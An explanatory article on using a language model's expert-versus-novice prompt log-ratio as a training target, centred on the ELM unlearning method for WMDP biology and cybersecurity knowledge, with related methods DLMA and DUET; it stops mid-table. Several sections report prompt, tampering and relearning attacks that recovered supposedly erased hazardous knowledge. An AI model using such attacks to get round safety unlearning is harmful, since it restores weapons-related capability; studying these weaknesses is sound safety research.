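# Using a model's own judgments of expertise as a training target

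## What the expert–novice ratio measures

The expert–novice ratio is the probability a language model gives a text after a prompt that describes the writer as an expert, divided by the probability it gives the same text after a prompt that describes the writer as a novice. Researchers usually take its logarithm. Several methods use the ratio, or a close variant, as a training target or to adjust a model's output as it runs. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, Erasure of Language Memory, which uses the ratio to remove a subject such as bioweapons from a model. These methods are practical because the ratio comes from the model itself, so researchers don't have to train a separate classifier. It is unclear whether the ratio tracks what experts know or only how they sound.

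A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of Australia?", after which a well-trained model assigns the highest probability to Canberra and small probabilities to Melbourne, Sydney and other cities. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. This product quickly becomes tiny as the text gets longer. If each of a hundred tokens has probability one half, the product is about 10⁻³⁰. People therefore work with log-probabilities, which can be added instead of multiplied. The natural logarithm of one half is about −0.69, so the log-probability of the same hundred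 tokens is about −69.

A persona prompt is an instruction or prefix specifying who is writing, such as "You are an expert in virology". It works because developers first train language models to predict a huge amount of text by many different people, and predicting the next line of a forum post well requires some representation of the person posting. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a current version of this idea, in which the model learns a repertoire of characters during that first stage and a prompt conditions it, in the probabilistic sense, on one sort of character. They are unsure how fully this explains the behavior of finished AI assistants.

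A prompt affects a model's output only while it is in the context. Self-distillation makes the effect permanent by training a copy of the model that does not see the prompt (the student) to match the next-token probabilities of a copy that does (the teacher).

Two further tools work on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes from text as it runs. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to find out whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether the author of a passage is a doctor. A steering vector is a direction in the space of activations that researchers add or subtract to change the model's behaviour.

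### What Bayes' rule makes of the ratio

Suppose someone picks one of two prompts, E (expert) or N (novice), lets the model write a text x, and shows only the text. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the prompt was E:

P(E | x) = P(x | E) · P(E) / P(x)

The same formula holds for N. Dividing one by the other cancels P(x):

P(E | x) / P(N | x) = [P(x | E) / P(x | N)] · [P(E) / P(N)]

Taking logarithms and moving the last term across leaves the log-ratio alone on the left:

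log P(x | E) − log P(x | N) = log [P(E | x) / P(N | x)] − log [P(E) / P(N)]

The expert–novice log-ratio equals the log-odds that the text followed the expert prompt, given the text, minus the same log-odds before reading it. If the two prompts were equally likely beforehand, the log-odds before reading are zero, and a log-ratio of 6 means odds of about 400 to 1 that the expert prompt produced the text.

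This identity has no term for truth. The log-ratio is positive when the model expects a sentence more from experts than from beginners, and negative in the reverse case, whether or not the sentence is true. It can track truth only if the writers whom the model associates with the expert prompt are right more often than the others.

Keskar and colleagues met the same problem in 2019 with their model, CTRL. They had trained it with a label in front of each document that named its source, such as Wikipedia or a particular Reddit forum. They then applied the same Bayes step in reverse, with equal priors, to rank the likely sources of a sentence. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three were Reddit's forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracies and science. Without the full stop, a forum for simple explanations came first and science second. The science forum was also in the top three for "Global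 warming is a real phenomenon", with or without the full stop. Keskar and colleagues warn that source attribution does not measure whether a sentence is true, and the sensitivity to a full stop suggests that much of the judgment depends on form.

CTRL's labels can be traced to known documents, but nobody labelled experts' writing with the phrase "as an expert in". The model learned the association from wherever the phrase happened to occur. A virologist writing for a journal does not open that way, because the byline and affiliation already indicate expertise. The phrase probably appears in court statements, cover letters, advertisements, newspaper columns and forum arguments, while "as a novice in" probably appears in requests for help. If so, the ratio partly measures a difference in genre between answering questions and asking them. Newer training data probably also contain many prompts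 that begin "You are an expert in", followed by an AI assistant's reply. Searching the training text could test some of these guesses, but the search would also need to cover related phrases, such as "as a cardiologist" and "I'm new to this", because models generalise across them.

### One token, worked through

Suppose a model is about to write the first word of an answer about how viruses protect their genes, and only three words are possible. To make the model write less like an expert, we multiply each word's base probability by (novice/expert)^η, which inverts the expert–novice ratio, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. The exponent η sets the strength of the change.

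| Candidate | Base | After expert prompt | After novice prompt | Novice/expert | Result at η = 1 | Result at η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capsid | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| germs | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.32 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| maybe | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 1.80 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

At η = 1 the technical word loses its lead and the three candidates are close together. At η = 5 the technical word has almost vanished, as intended, but the top candidate is the hedging word "maybe". It overtakes "germs" once η passes about 1.3, when its higher ratio outweighs its lower starting point.

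The novice prompt alone still makes "capsid" the most likely word and gives "maybe" a probability of only 0.27. The target at η = 5 hedges almost three times as often, so it greatly exaggerates the model's own picture of a novice. Since "maybe" is a hedge rather than a false answer, most of the change in this example is in register, meaning the style of a text (vocabulary, hedging, formality, layout) apart from what it asserts.

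Register can outweigh truth in the expert–novice ratio, and the problem gets worse in longer texts because the log-ratio of a text is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Register affects nearly every token, so a difference of 0.05 per token adds up to 5 over a hundred tokens, while the truth of the same passage may depend on a single "not".

### Earlier methods with the same subtraction

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) already used the words "expert" and "amateur", but for two different models. The method subtracted the log-probabilities of a small model from those of a large one (OPT-125M and OPT-13B in one pairing) and chose text that scored high on the difference. The paper found that this difference, used alone, can score implausible tokens too high and obvious ones too low. In a passage where the right continuation was "1961", the fragment "NetMessage"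 had a probability of only 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one, but its log-ratio of 10.6 was the highest of any token. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability near 0.99, so the correct ending of "unicorn" scores almost zero. To fix this, the method adds a plausibility limit, which discards every token whose probability under the large model is less than a tenth of that of the model's top choice.

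*Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) puts an exponent on the ratio, much like η above, and shows that as the exponent grows, the output collapses onto whichever token has the highest ratio. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a 65-billion-parameter model scored 51.0% by itself, 56.8% when contrasted with a much smaller model, and 52.0% when contrasted with a copy of itself that had wrong worked solutions in its prompt. The badly prompted copy was still too capable to provide a useful contrast, solving 41.3% of the problems. This matters for persona prompts because a novice prompt also changes what the model writes without changing its weights. The model keeps knowledge that a smaller model lacks, so the contrast may contain much less knowledge than the word "novice" suggests. Wrong worked solutions are not a novice persona, though,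 and a more disabling prompt might have done better. Even with the smaller model as the contrast, factual recall fell a little, from 72.2% to 69.9% on the trivia set TriviaQA.

Classifier-free guidance came to text from image generation. In *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) applied the Bayes step above to compare a prompt c with no prompt, and sampled each word w in proportion to P(w | c)^γ / P(w)^(γ−1). At γ = 1 this is ordinary prompting, and above 1 it exaggerates the prompt's effect. They also allowed a "negative prompt" in place of no prompt. With an expert prompt as c and a novice prompt as the negative prompt, their formula contains exactly the expert–novice ratio. At γ = 1.5 the smallest LLaMA model rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. But all four LLaMA models got worse on TriviaQA, the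 smallest falling from 56.0% to 52.7%. The prompts were the test questions, not personas, but the result suggests that amplifying a prompt need not make answers truer. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds contrastive decoding's plausibility limit to guidance. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that guidance never became common in running language models, and uses it in training instead.

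The training method dates from 2021, when *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues, introduced context distillation. This trains a model to match, without a prompt, the probabilities it gave with a fixed prompt. The prompt in the paper consisted of fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Training on the prompt's text would have had a different effect. In the paper's toy example, a model that reads the numbers 1 to 63 expects 64 next, but training on that list does not make a model start out expecting 64. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) generalised the method to use separate templates for the teacher and the student.

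*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of context distillation in which the student writes its own answers without the prompt and the prompted teacher scores them token by token. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered 59.4% of a set of medical questions correctly without a prompt and 66.4% with a prompt that earlier work had optimised for medicine. After this training it answered 76.3% correctly without the prompt, about ten points more than the prompted model. Something in the training process must have helped beyond the effect of reading the prompt, so crediting such a gain to a persona requires a control for the training itself.

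### Three claims about knowledge

"The ratio tracks knowledge" can mean at least three things. The recognition claim is that the ratio picks out authors who know their subject. The truth claim is that it favours true statements over false ones. The capability claim is that training on the ratio changes what a model can do, not just how it writes.

A language model can learn to distinguish types of author without learning whose beliefs are true. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and the rest believed everything in both. Nothing in the data marked either set as true. A small network was trained on the articles without author labels, and a linear probe on its activations after five tokens identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. Setting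 the network's starting state to the average for one type, a method similar to using a steering vector, made it write that type's propositions 89% of the time.

Conversely, a ratio might be higher on average for true statements and still fail to distinguish a professor from an amateur who has copied out an encyclopedia entry.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) argue in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that recognising the author helps a model distinguish truth from falsehood when truthful authors have something in common. They trained small models on equations by invented authors, where each operator had a true and a false reading. When some training authors were reliable across all operators, the model correctly predicted that a new reliable author would use the true reading of an operator it had never seen that author use. When the training authors were right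 about different operators, with little overlap, the model predicted the false reading for the most truthful new author, because the most similar training author had used the false reading of that operator.

Their evidence from a real model supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Fine-tuning the Alpaca model on true answers raised its truthfulness from 39% to 74% on questions about unrelated facts. But Joshi and colleagues concede that the shared features may be spurious, and that "no" is often the right answer in their question set. The claim that the expert–novice ratio measures truth therefore depends on the empirical question of whether the people who sound like experts to the model are also right, and across how many subjects.

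The same arithmetic experiments bear on capability. Just before the model wrote an answer, probes could read both the true and the false result from its activations, with accuracies between 79% and 100%, whichever kind of author it was imitating. Control probes for an unrelated operation stayed below 48%. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and outputs the one that fits the author. If large models work the same way, training towards the novice could change which answer the model outputs while it still computes the correct one. The models tested had four layers, however, and both answers were equally easy to compute. Training could also cause a real loss of capability even if the ratio had never distinguished true statements from false ones. For example, driving out technical vocabulary might ruin a model's answers to technical questions.

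### Separating register from truth

An expert's correct paragraph and a beginner's mistaken one differ in both register and truth, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects on the log-ratio. A two-by-two design varies register and truth separately by putting a true and a false version of each statement in both expert and plain wording, then recording the log-ratio for all four. The values below are invented.

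| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Expert wording | "The capsid, a protein shell, encloses the viral genome": +6 | "The capsid, a phospholipid shell, encloses the viral genome": +5 |
| Plain wording | "A virus keeps its genes in a shell made of protein": −3 | "A virus keeps its genes in a shell made of fat": −4 |

The expert row averages 5.5 and the plain row −3.5, a register effect of 9. The true column averages 1.5 and the false column 0.5, a truth effect of 1. The ratio therefore favours true statements, but only weakly. It also scores the false statement in expert wording 8 points above the true one in plain wording, so a model trained on it would learn mostly to change its wording. Someone who compared only the true statement in expert wording with the false one in plain wording would find a gap of 10 and might well attribute it to knowledge.

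One set of four sentences proves little, because "phospholipid" is a more technical word than "protein", so swapping them also changes the register somewhat. The design needs many statements, with the more technical word on the false side about as often as on the true side. Reporting the four cells separately would also help. If the ratio separated true from false only in expert wording, averaging would halve the effect and hide where it came from. Measuring capability requires a different experiment: training a model on the ratio, testing it with questions in both kinds of wording, and scoring the answers only for content.

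## Erasing a subject by training the model to write like a novice

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains a model on the inverted expert–novice ratio. Its developers tested what the trained model could still answer, so their results give direct evidence on the capability claim. Gandikota and colleagues posted the method in October 2024 and published it at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. They aim at unlearning, further training that removes a body of knowledge from a model while leaving the rest. They want the trained model to fail questions about the erased subject, write fluently when the subject comes up, and do everything else as well as before.

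### From two prefixes to a training target

ELM needs a collection of texts about the subject, called the forget corpus. Gandikota and colleagues took 5,000 passages on biology and 1,000 on cybersecurity, each at most 700 characters long, from the corpus that accompanies their test questions. The original model processes each passage with no prefix, with an expert prefix and with a novice prefix. The expert prefix is "You are an expert in" followed by keywords for the subject. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) gives the novice prefix as "As a novice in bioweapons".

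At every position in the passage, the three sets of next-token probabilities combine into one target:

P_target(w) ∝ P(w) · [P(w | novice prefix) / P(w | expert prefix)]^η

This is the formula from the capsid example, and Gandikota and colleagues derive it by the same Bayes step, treating the language model as a classifier of its own text. They also allow "expert in biology" in place of the novice, but the result is then no longer an expert–novice ratio, because it compares experts in two subjects, bioweapons and biology, instead of two levels of expertise in bioweapons.

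The erase loss then pulls a copy of the model towards the target. The copy sees the passage without any prefix, and the loss is the cross-entropy

L_erase = −Σ P_target(w) · log P_copy(w),

summed over the vocabulary and averaged over positions. It is smallest when the copy's probabilities equal the target's. ELM is therefore a kind of self-distillation, except that the teacher is a calculation from three runs of the original model and not simply a prompted copy.

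Used alone, this loss would damage the model well beyond the chosen subject. A retain loss applies the same penalty to other text, such as Wikipedia articles or harmless biology, with the original model's probabilities as the target. A fluency loss trains what the model writes when someone raises the erased subject. The original model continues a passage from the forget corpus, choosing its words by the target formula, and the copy learns to produce that continuation. Only the generated words count towards the loss, so it doesn't train the copy to write the passage itself. For smaller models, Gandikota and colleagues also begin the continuation with a line that describes the concept as harmful and proposes to "change the topic to something more fun and interesting". The training minimises a weighted sum of the three losses.

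ELM keeps most of the model's weights fixed and trains low-rank adapters, which add the product of two much thinner matrices to a weight matrix. At rank 4, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 33,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Gandikota and colleagues put adapters on layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B, their main test model, because changing early layers erased more than changing late ones. Changing the rank made no clear difference. Retraining layers 4 to 7 without the low-rank limit erased slightly more, but it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 58.5% to 45.2%, while the adapters lowered it to 56.6%.

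### What an exponent of 500 does

The paper sets the strength η at 500. In the capsid example, η = 5 already gives "maybe" three quarters of the probability. At η = 500, "maybe" is about 10⁶⁷ times as likely as "germs", so the target puts practically all the probability on a single word.

Very small differences are enough to produce this. If the novice prefix favours one token over another by 1%, raising 1.01 to the power of 500 multiplies the odds by about 145. The original probabilities hardly matter. If one token has a base probability of one half and another has one in a billion, but the second has a novice/expert ratio 5% higher, the second ends up about 80 times as likely as the first. Contrastive decoding needed a plausibility limit to exclude such tokens, and ELM's published formula has none.

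So if training uses the exponent exactly as the formula has it, the copy learns to predict whichever token the novice prefix raises most at each position, relative to the expert prefix, rather than to match the model's picture of a novice. That token may be one a novice would almost never write. Rounding may also play a part. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If the model's raw scores (logits) were in that format, multiplying one rounding step by 500 would change the odds by a factor of more than 10¹³, so the predicted token would be close to arbitrary where the two prefixes made little difference.

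A large exponent is plausibly needed because the passages come from technical writing. After a few sentences, the model has good evidence that the author is an expert, regardless of the prefix. The two prefixed runs should then give similar probabilities, so a modest exponent would leave the target close to the original. The paper's comparison fits this explanation, since lower values of η erased less and did less damage to general ability. Even with a large exponent, the trained copy never reaches the extreme target, because small adapters on four layers must also satisfy the retain and fluency losses.

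### Scores on the erased subjects

Gandikota and colleagues tested the result on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The questions are a proxy because they test knowledge related to weapons and attacks without asking for instructions. WMDP checks whether a model has lost an ability, as *EvoMU* (2026) explains, whereas some unlearning benchmarks check whether it has forgotten particular documents. Guessing among the four options scores 25%, which *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still uses as the goal. To check that other knowledge survives, researchers use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics.

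The table gives percentages of correct answers before and after ELM.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 → 28.7 | 44.3 → 26.4 | 59.7 → 55.4 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 82.4 → 33.7 | 54.8 → 28.2 | 77.7 → 75.2 |

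On Zephyr-7B, ELM removed 88% of the above-chance score in biology and 89% in cybersecurity, while lowering the MMLU score by two points. Biology scores didn't quite fall to chance. A model guessing at random on the 1,270 questions would score within about 2.4 points of 25% in 95% of cases, and all five models scored above that range. The two largest stayed about eight points above chance.

These scores are hard to explain by register alone. The usual procedure counts the most probable of the four options as the model's answer. The model doesn't have to write a technical sentence, so one that had only learned to prefer plain words could still pick the correct letter. But *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that the verdict on an unlearning method can change drastically between tasks that require choosing an answer and tasks that require generating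 one.

The results also don't show that unlearning needs an expert–novice ratio. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, uses neither an expert nor a novice. On Zephyr-7B, it scored almost the same as ELM: 30.5% in biology, 27.3% in cybersecurity and 57.5% on MMLU. RMU pushes the model's activations on forget text towards a fixed random target. *Forget What Comes Next* points out that if the activations all reach this target, later layers receive the same input whatever the question was, so the model cannot give different answers.

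ELM looked much better than RMU on other models in the original comparison, but the gap was probably due to tuning. Gandikota and colleagues had to tune RMU for Llama3-8B-Instruct themselves, and it only brought biology down to 46.2%. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which Gandikota also co-wrote, later reported 26% in biology for RMU and 24% for ELM on the same model, with 59% on MMLU for both.

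ELM's clearer advantage on Zephyr-7B is in fluency. Gandikota and colleagues measured how predictable the model's text on the erased subjects was to a second language model. Lower scores on this measure, called reverse perplexity, mean more predictable text. The original model scored 6.0, ELM 10.9 and RMU 24.8. RMU's output on these subjects often degenerates into gibberish.

They also applied ELM to the Harry Potter novels, using 3,000 passages and the Llama-2-7B Chat model. Accuracy on questions about the books fell from 66.4% to 38.3%, and MMLU fell from 47.0% to 45.3%. About a third of the score above chance remained, far more than in biology. The test is still relevant to the question of register, because a Harry Potter expert is a fan with no professional prose style. If the ratio captured only academic style, training should have had little effect on knowledge of the books. However,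 the ratio could also have captured the names of characters and places, which an expert prefix presumably makes more likely.

### A random target in place of the novice

The best evidence of what the ratio contributes is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method at a time. These are the results on Zephyr-7B, with the original model and full ELM for comparison.

| Training | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
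|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 |
| Random target in the erase loss | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 |
| Random text in the fluency loss | 29.8 | 30.0 | 56.6 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 |

A low WMDP score can mean that training has ruined the model as a whole, not just erased the intended subject. In the last row, the model trained without the retain loss scores at chance in both erased subjects, but it also scores at chance on MMLU for this reason.

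For the random target, Gandikota and colleagues replaced the logits in the erase loss with a random tensor (an array of random numbers), according to their project page. This removed only 6.5 points in biology, compared with 34.7 for full ELM, and 15.6 points in cybersecurity, compared with 17.1. The expert–novice contrast therefore mattered a great deal in biology but hardly at all in cybersecurity.

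*SHRED* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the cybersecurity result. It estimates that the forget corpus teaches the answers to only about 10 to 15% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions, so a method that lowers the score by much more than that must be disrupting the whole domain. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from five questions. The explanation fits the ablation, since a method can disrupt a domain without any information about who knows what. However, the disruption can't have been general, because the MMLU score barely changed.

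The biology result is weaker evidence that the ratio carries knowledge than it appears, because the random target differs from the real one in more than its content. With η = 500, the real target puts nearly all its weight on one token, while random logits may spread the weight over thousands. The real target also has a consistent direction, because the novice prefix probably raises the probability of similar words in passage after passage. If the code drew new random numbers each time, the copy could do no better than predict their average, which would teach it to be less certain about the next word without changing which answer it ranks highest. RMU succeeded in biology with a random but fixed target, which suggests that consistency may be what matters.

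A more informative control would use two prompts that differ only in register, such as "You are a virologist writing for a journal" and "You are a virologist chatting with a friend". Both writers know the same virology. Researchers could replace the novice prompt with the chatty one and keep the exponent, losses and layers the same. If the biology score still fell to about 30%, ELM's effect would not require a difference in knowledge between an expert and a novice. If it stayed near 58%, the effect would depend on that difference. Gandikota and colleagues did not run this control, so their biology result is compatible with either explanation.

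Their other rows do separate the effect of the erase loss from that of training on novice-like continuations. Without the erase loss, the copy still learned from continuations that the novice formula had produced, but its biology score did not fall. With the erase loss but random Wikipedia text in the fluency loss, biology fell to 29.8%, the same as in full ELM. Training on novice-like continuations was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the loss of answers. The erase loss caused the drop on its own, though it also takes its target from the ratio.

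### How the trained models write

When asked how the genomes of two virus families affect vaccine development, the ELM version of Zephyr-7B began "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant" and then called the subject too dangerous to pursue. When asked about a protein of the Epstein–Barr virus, it rambled about computer viruses and wrote "does the novice writer really not know the connection to EBV". Given a prompt containing code for a hacking tool, it confessed to being "a total rubbish coder".

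The changes of topic and the remarks about danger echo the line that Gandikota and colleagues inserted during fluency training, so they aren't evidence about the ratio. That line probably also explains much of why *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* describes ELM's outputs as "refusal-like".

The "maybe" and the apologies are better evidence of imitated style. People who know little virology don't usually announce it, but give a vague answer or a wrong one, often with confidence. In these samples the model produces the signs by which a reader would recognise a beginner, which don't reflect what a novice believes about viruses. The phrase "the novice writer" doesn't either, since it repeats a word from the prefix. Language models tend to raise the probability of words already in their context, so a prefix containing "novice" makes that word more likely. This increases the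 word's ratio, and a large exponent magnifies the effect.

The content of the samples isn't a novice's either. A beginner might guess "alpha dominant" from the sound of the word, but the answer to a question about reverse genetics was a page of misattributed quotations. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the text sometimes lacks coherence and suggest that the change to the probabilities may be too strong. The model behaved almost normally on unrelated prompts. Its recipe for chocolate cake matched the original model's nearly word for word, except for an added cup of chocolate chips.

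Larger models depended less on the fluency loss. Without it, reverse perplexity on Zephyr-7B rose to 29.8. On Llama3-70B it was 4.3 without the loss and 4.8 with it, and Qwen2.5-32B also changed little. Gandikota and colleagues think larger models are better internal classifiers, so the models' ratios define a better target. That may be right, but fluent text shows only that the target was easier to turn into prose. A large model could be better at recognising how a novice sounds without being better at recognising what a novice doesn't know. If anything, the biology scores count against their explanation, since the two largest models ended slightly further above chance than Zephyr-7B.

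### Whether the knowledge is gone

A low score can mean that the model no longer has the knowledge or no longer uses it. To tell which, Gandikota and colleagues used linear probes for the correct answers. After ELM, the probes' accuracy was close to chance at every layer in both subjects. An automated search for prompts that would draw out the knowledge also failed after 5,000 steps, but succeeded on the original models within 200.

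They then retrained the ELM model on the forget corpus. Its biology score rose from 29.7% to 42.2% and its cybersecurity score from 27.2% to 29.4%, both well short of the original scores. They conclude that the knowledge can return but is harder to bring back. The corpus contains biology, so the model may have either recovered old biology knowledge or learned some of it again.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a cleaner design. It retrains a model on some of the erased facts and tests it on other, largely unrelated ones, so any improvement on the second group is unlikely to come from new learning. One variant of RMU had lowered the cybersecurity score to 28.0%, but retraining raised it to 50.5%. With a newer combination of methods, the biology score rose only from 22.8% to 26.4%, so scores can stay near chance after such retraining. The comparison did not include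 ELM.

Independent tests of ELM have been less favourable than its developers' own. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, ELM had one of the best scores for removing biology knowledge without harming the model. But the most effective of their stress tests raised its accuracy from 24% back to 71%, the same as the original model under its own strongest test of that kind. RMU reached 57%. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, recovered 57.3% accuracy in biology from an ELM model, compared with 66.5% for the original.

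Jang and colleagues did not retrain the model, so it could not have relearned the answers. The knowledge behind about three quarters of its original score above chance must still have been in its weights. This is strong evidence against the strong form of the capability claim, that training towards the novice removes what the expert knew.

Jang and colleagues could recover the answer with probes under their test conditions. This doesn't contradict the developers' near-chance probe results, which show that the answer was not readable when the model processed an ordinary question, because a model's activations depend on the input as well as on the weights. Jang and colleagues describe ELM as suppressing knowledge at the output, but the original probe results suggest that the interruption happens earlier. When an ELM model processes an ordinary biology question, the correct answer is apparently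 absent from its activations, whereas the small arithmetic models of Joshi and colleagues had the correct result in their activations even when they gave a different one. The most likely explanation is that the adapters on layers 4 to 7 stop such questions from triggering recall, while most of the stored facts remain in the weights.

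## Three other methods that train a model on its own prompted behaviour

Three other methods train a model on its own prompted behaviour, but with prompts quite different from ELM's. One contrasts an ethical prompt with an unethical one, another instructs the model to refuse a subject, and the third uses descriptions of experts with no novice for comparison.

### Scoring answers with a good and a bad prompt

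Developers often teach a model which answers people prefer by collecting human judgments on pairs of answers, but these judgments are expensive to collect. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced Direct Large Model Alignment (DLMA), a method that replaces the judgments with a pair of prompts. The model answers each question twice, once after a prompt that labels the coming answer a "law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response" and once after a prompt that labels it an "illegal, unethical, toxic response". To train for helpfulness, the prompts label the answers helpful or unhelpful instead.

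The same model then scores the pair. If a₁ is the answer written under the positive prompt p₊ and a₂ the one written under the negative prompt p₋, the score for a question q is

R = log [P(a₁ | p₊, q) / P(a₁ | p₋, q)] − log [P(a₂ | p₊, q) / P(a₂ | p₋, q)]

Each half is the same kind of log-ratio used throughout this subject, but with different prompts. By Bayes' rule, R measures how much more a₁ looks like it came from the positive prompt than a₂ does. The prior odds are the same for both answers, so they cancel.

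The last step is a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. If Δ(a) is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began and σ is the logistic function, the loss is

L = −log σ(0.1 · [Δ(a₁) − Δ(a₂)] − 0.2 · R)

with R limited to between −40 and 40. As the formula stands, a₁ always counts as the preferred answer, and R only sets how hard training pushes towards it. At the start the push is proportional to σ(0.2 · R), which is 0.5 for a score of zero and nearly 1 for a score of 30. For the question "What's the easiest way to make someone cry?", the positive prompt produced the advice to say you never loved them, and the negative prompt produced a remark about onions. The score was −6, so it correctly favoured the onions. Training would still push towards the cruel answer, but with less than half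 the force of a neutral pair.

Liu and colleagues justify the score by assuming that, for any attribute, such as harmlessness, there is some pair of prompts for which a token's log-ratio equals the amount by which that token improves the answer. They concede that this assumption may be a little strong. For example, if a user writes "I hate my teacher" and the reply begins "That is", the word "not" makes the reply safer and should be more likely under the positive prompt, while "good" should be more likely under the negative one.

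Using DLMA with expert and novice prompts would mean assuming that a word is more likely to come from an expert exactly to the extent that it makes the answer more knowledgeable. A word that affects only the register would then need a log-ratio of zero, which is hard to believe of "maybe" or "capsid". With the invented values for the four capsid sentences, DLMA would give the false technical sentence a higher score than the true plain one.

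The method worked well for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model beat the original on 55% of questions from a safety dataset and lost on 8%. It also beat the original model running with the positive prompt, by 47% to 18%, so training did more than reproduce the prompt's effect. It beat a model trained by DPO on human judgments by 45% to 34%. It beat a version trained without the score in the loss by 30% to 17%, a smaller margin than its lead over the original model, so much of the benefit came from the contrasting answers themselves.

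The score's accuracy in picking the better answer depends on who wrote the answers. On pairs that the model had generated, the score's choice matched GPT-4's 77.4% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model and 81.6% for the 13-billion one. When asked in words which answer was better, the same models matched GPT-4 only 55.5% and 56.5% of the time. Part of the score's success may be trivial, since the answer from the positive prompt is usually better and usually gets the higher score. But Liu and colleagues also generated pairs from a single prompt, where this explanation doesn't apply, and GPT-4's preference still rose with the score.

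On answers that were already in the dataset, agreement fell to 53.8% and 54.4%, little better than chance. Liu and colleagues explain that texts from other sources differ in more ways than the attribute in question, whereas a model's own answers are otherwise similar. The recognition claim may fail for the same reason, since it concerns texts by different people. An expert–novice ratio could fail even on the model's own answers, because the two prompts change both register and content.

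Later work kept the subtraction but applied it between models rather than between prompts. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses the difference in log-probability between an aligned model and a reference model as a reward, and shows that this reward has the same form as contrastive decoding. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that training this type of reward on preferred and rejected answers can lower the reward for an answer that means the same as a preferred one but shares few tokens with it. DPO trains this kind of reward, so rewarding "the capsid encloses the genome" might make "the virus keeps its genes in a shell" less likely, although both are true.

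### Training towards a refusal

DUET (Distilled Unlearning from an Efficient Teacher; Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) has the same purpose as ELM but doesn't use a ratio. It instructs the teacher to withhold a subject and trains the student to respond in the same way without the instruction. The biology prompt instructs the teacher to refuse questions about biological weapons and dangerous pathogens "for safety reasons". The cybersecurity prompt gives it a fixed refusal sentence to use. The Harry Potter prompt instructs it to answer "as if you never knew about it", which is closer to a novice prompt. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, refined the wording of these prompts.

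The method trains the student only on the first token of the reply, matching the teacher's logits for the 1,000 tokens the teacher ranks highest. It treats harmless questions the same way, since the teacher should ignore an irrelevant instruction and answer normally. For Harry Potter, 100 questions about the books and 100 about other things were enough. Nobody checks individual replies during training, so the evidence that the method worked comes from tests afterwards.

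The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B. The first two columns give the percentage overlap in wording between the model's answers and reference answers, on 500 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about other subjects. Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the text to be erased, NPO (negative preference optimisation) uses that text as an example of what not to write, and refusal training trains the model on written refusals.

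| Model | Harry Potter | Other subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
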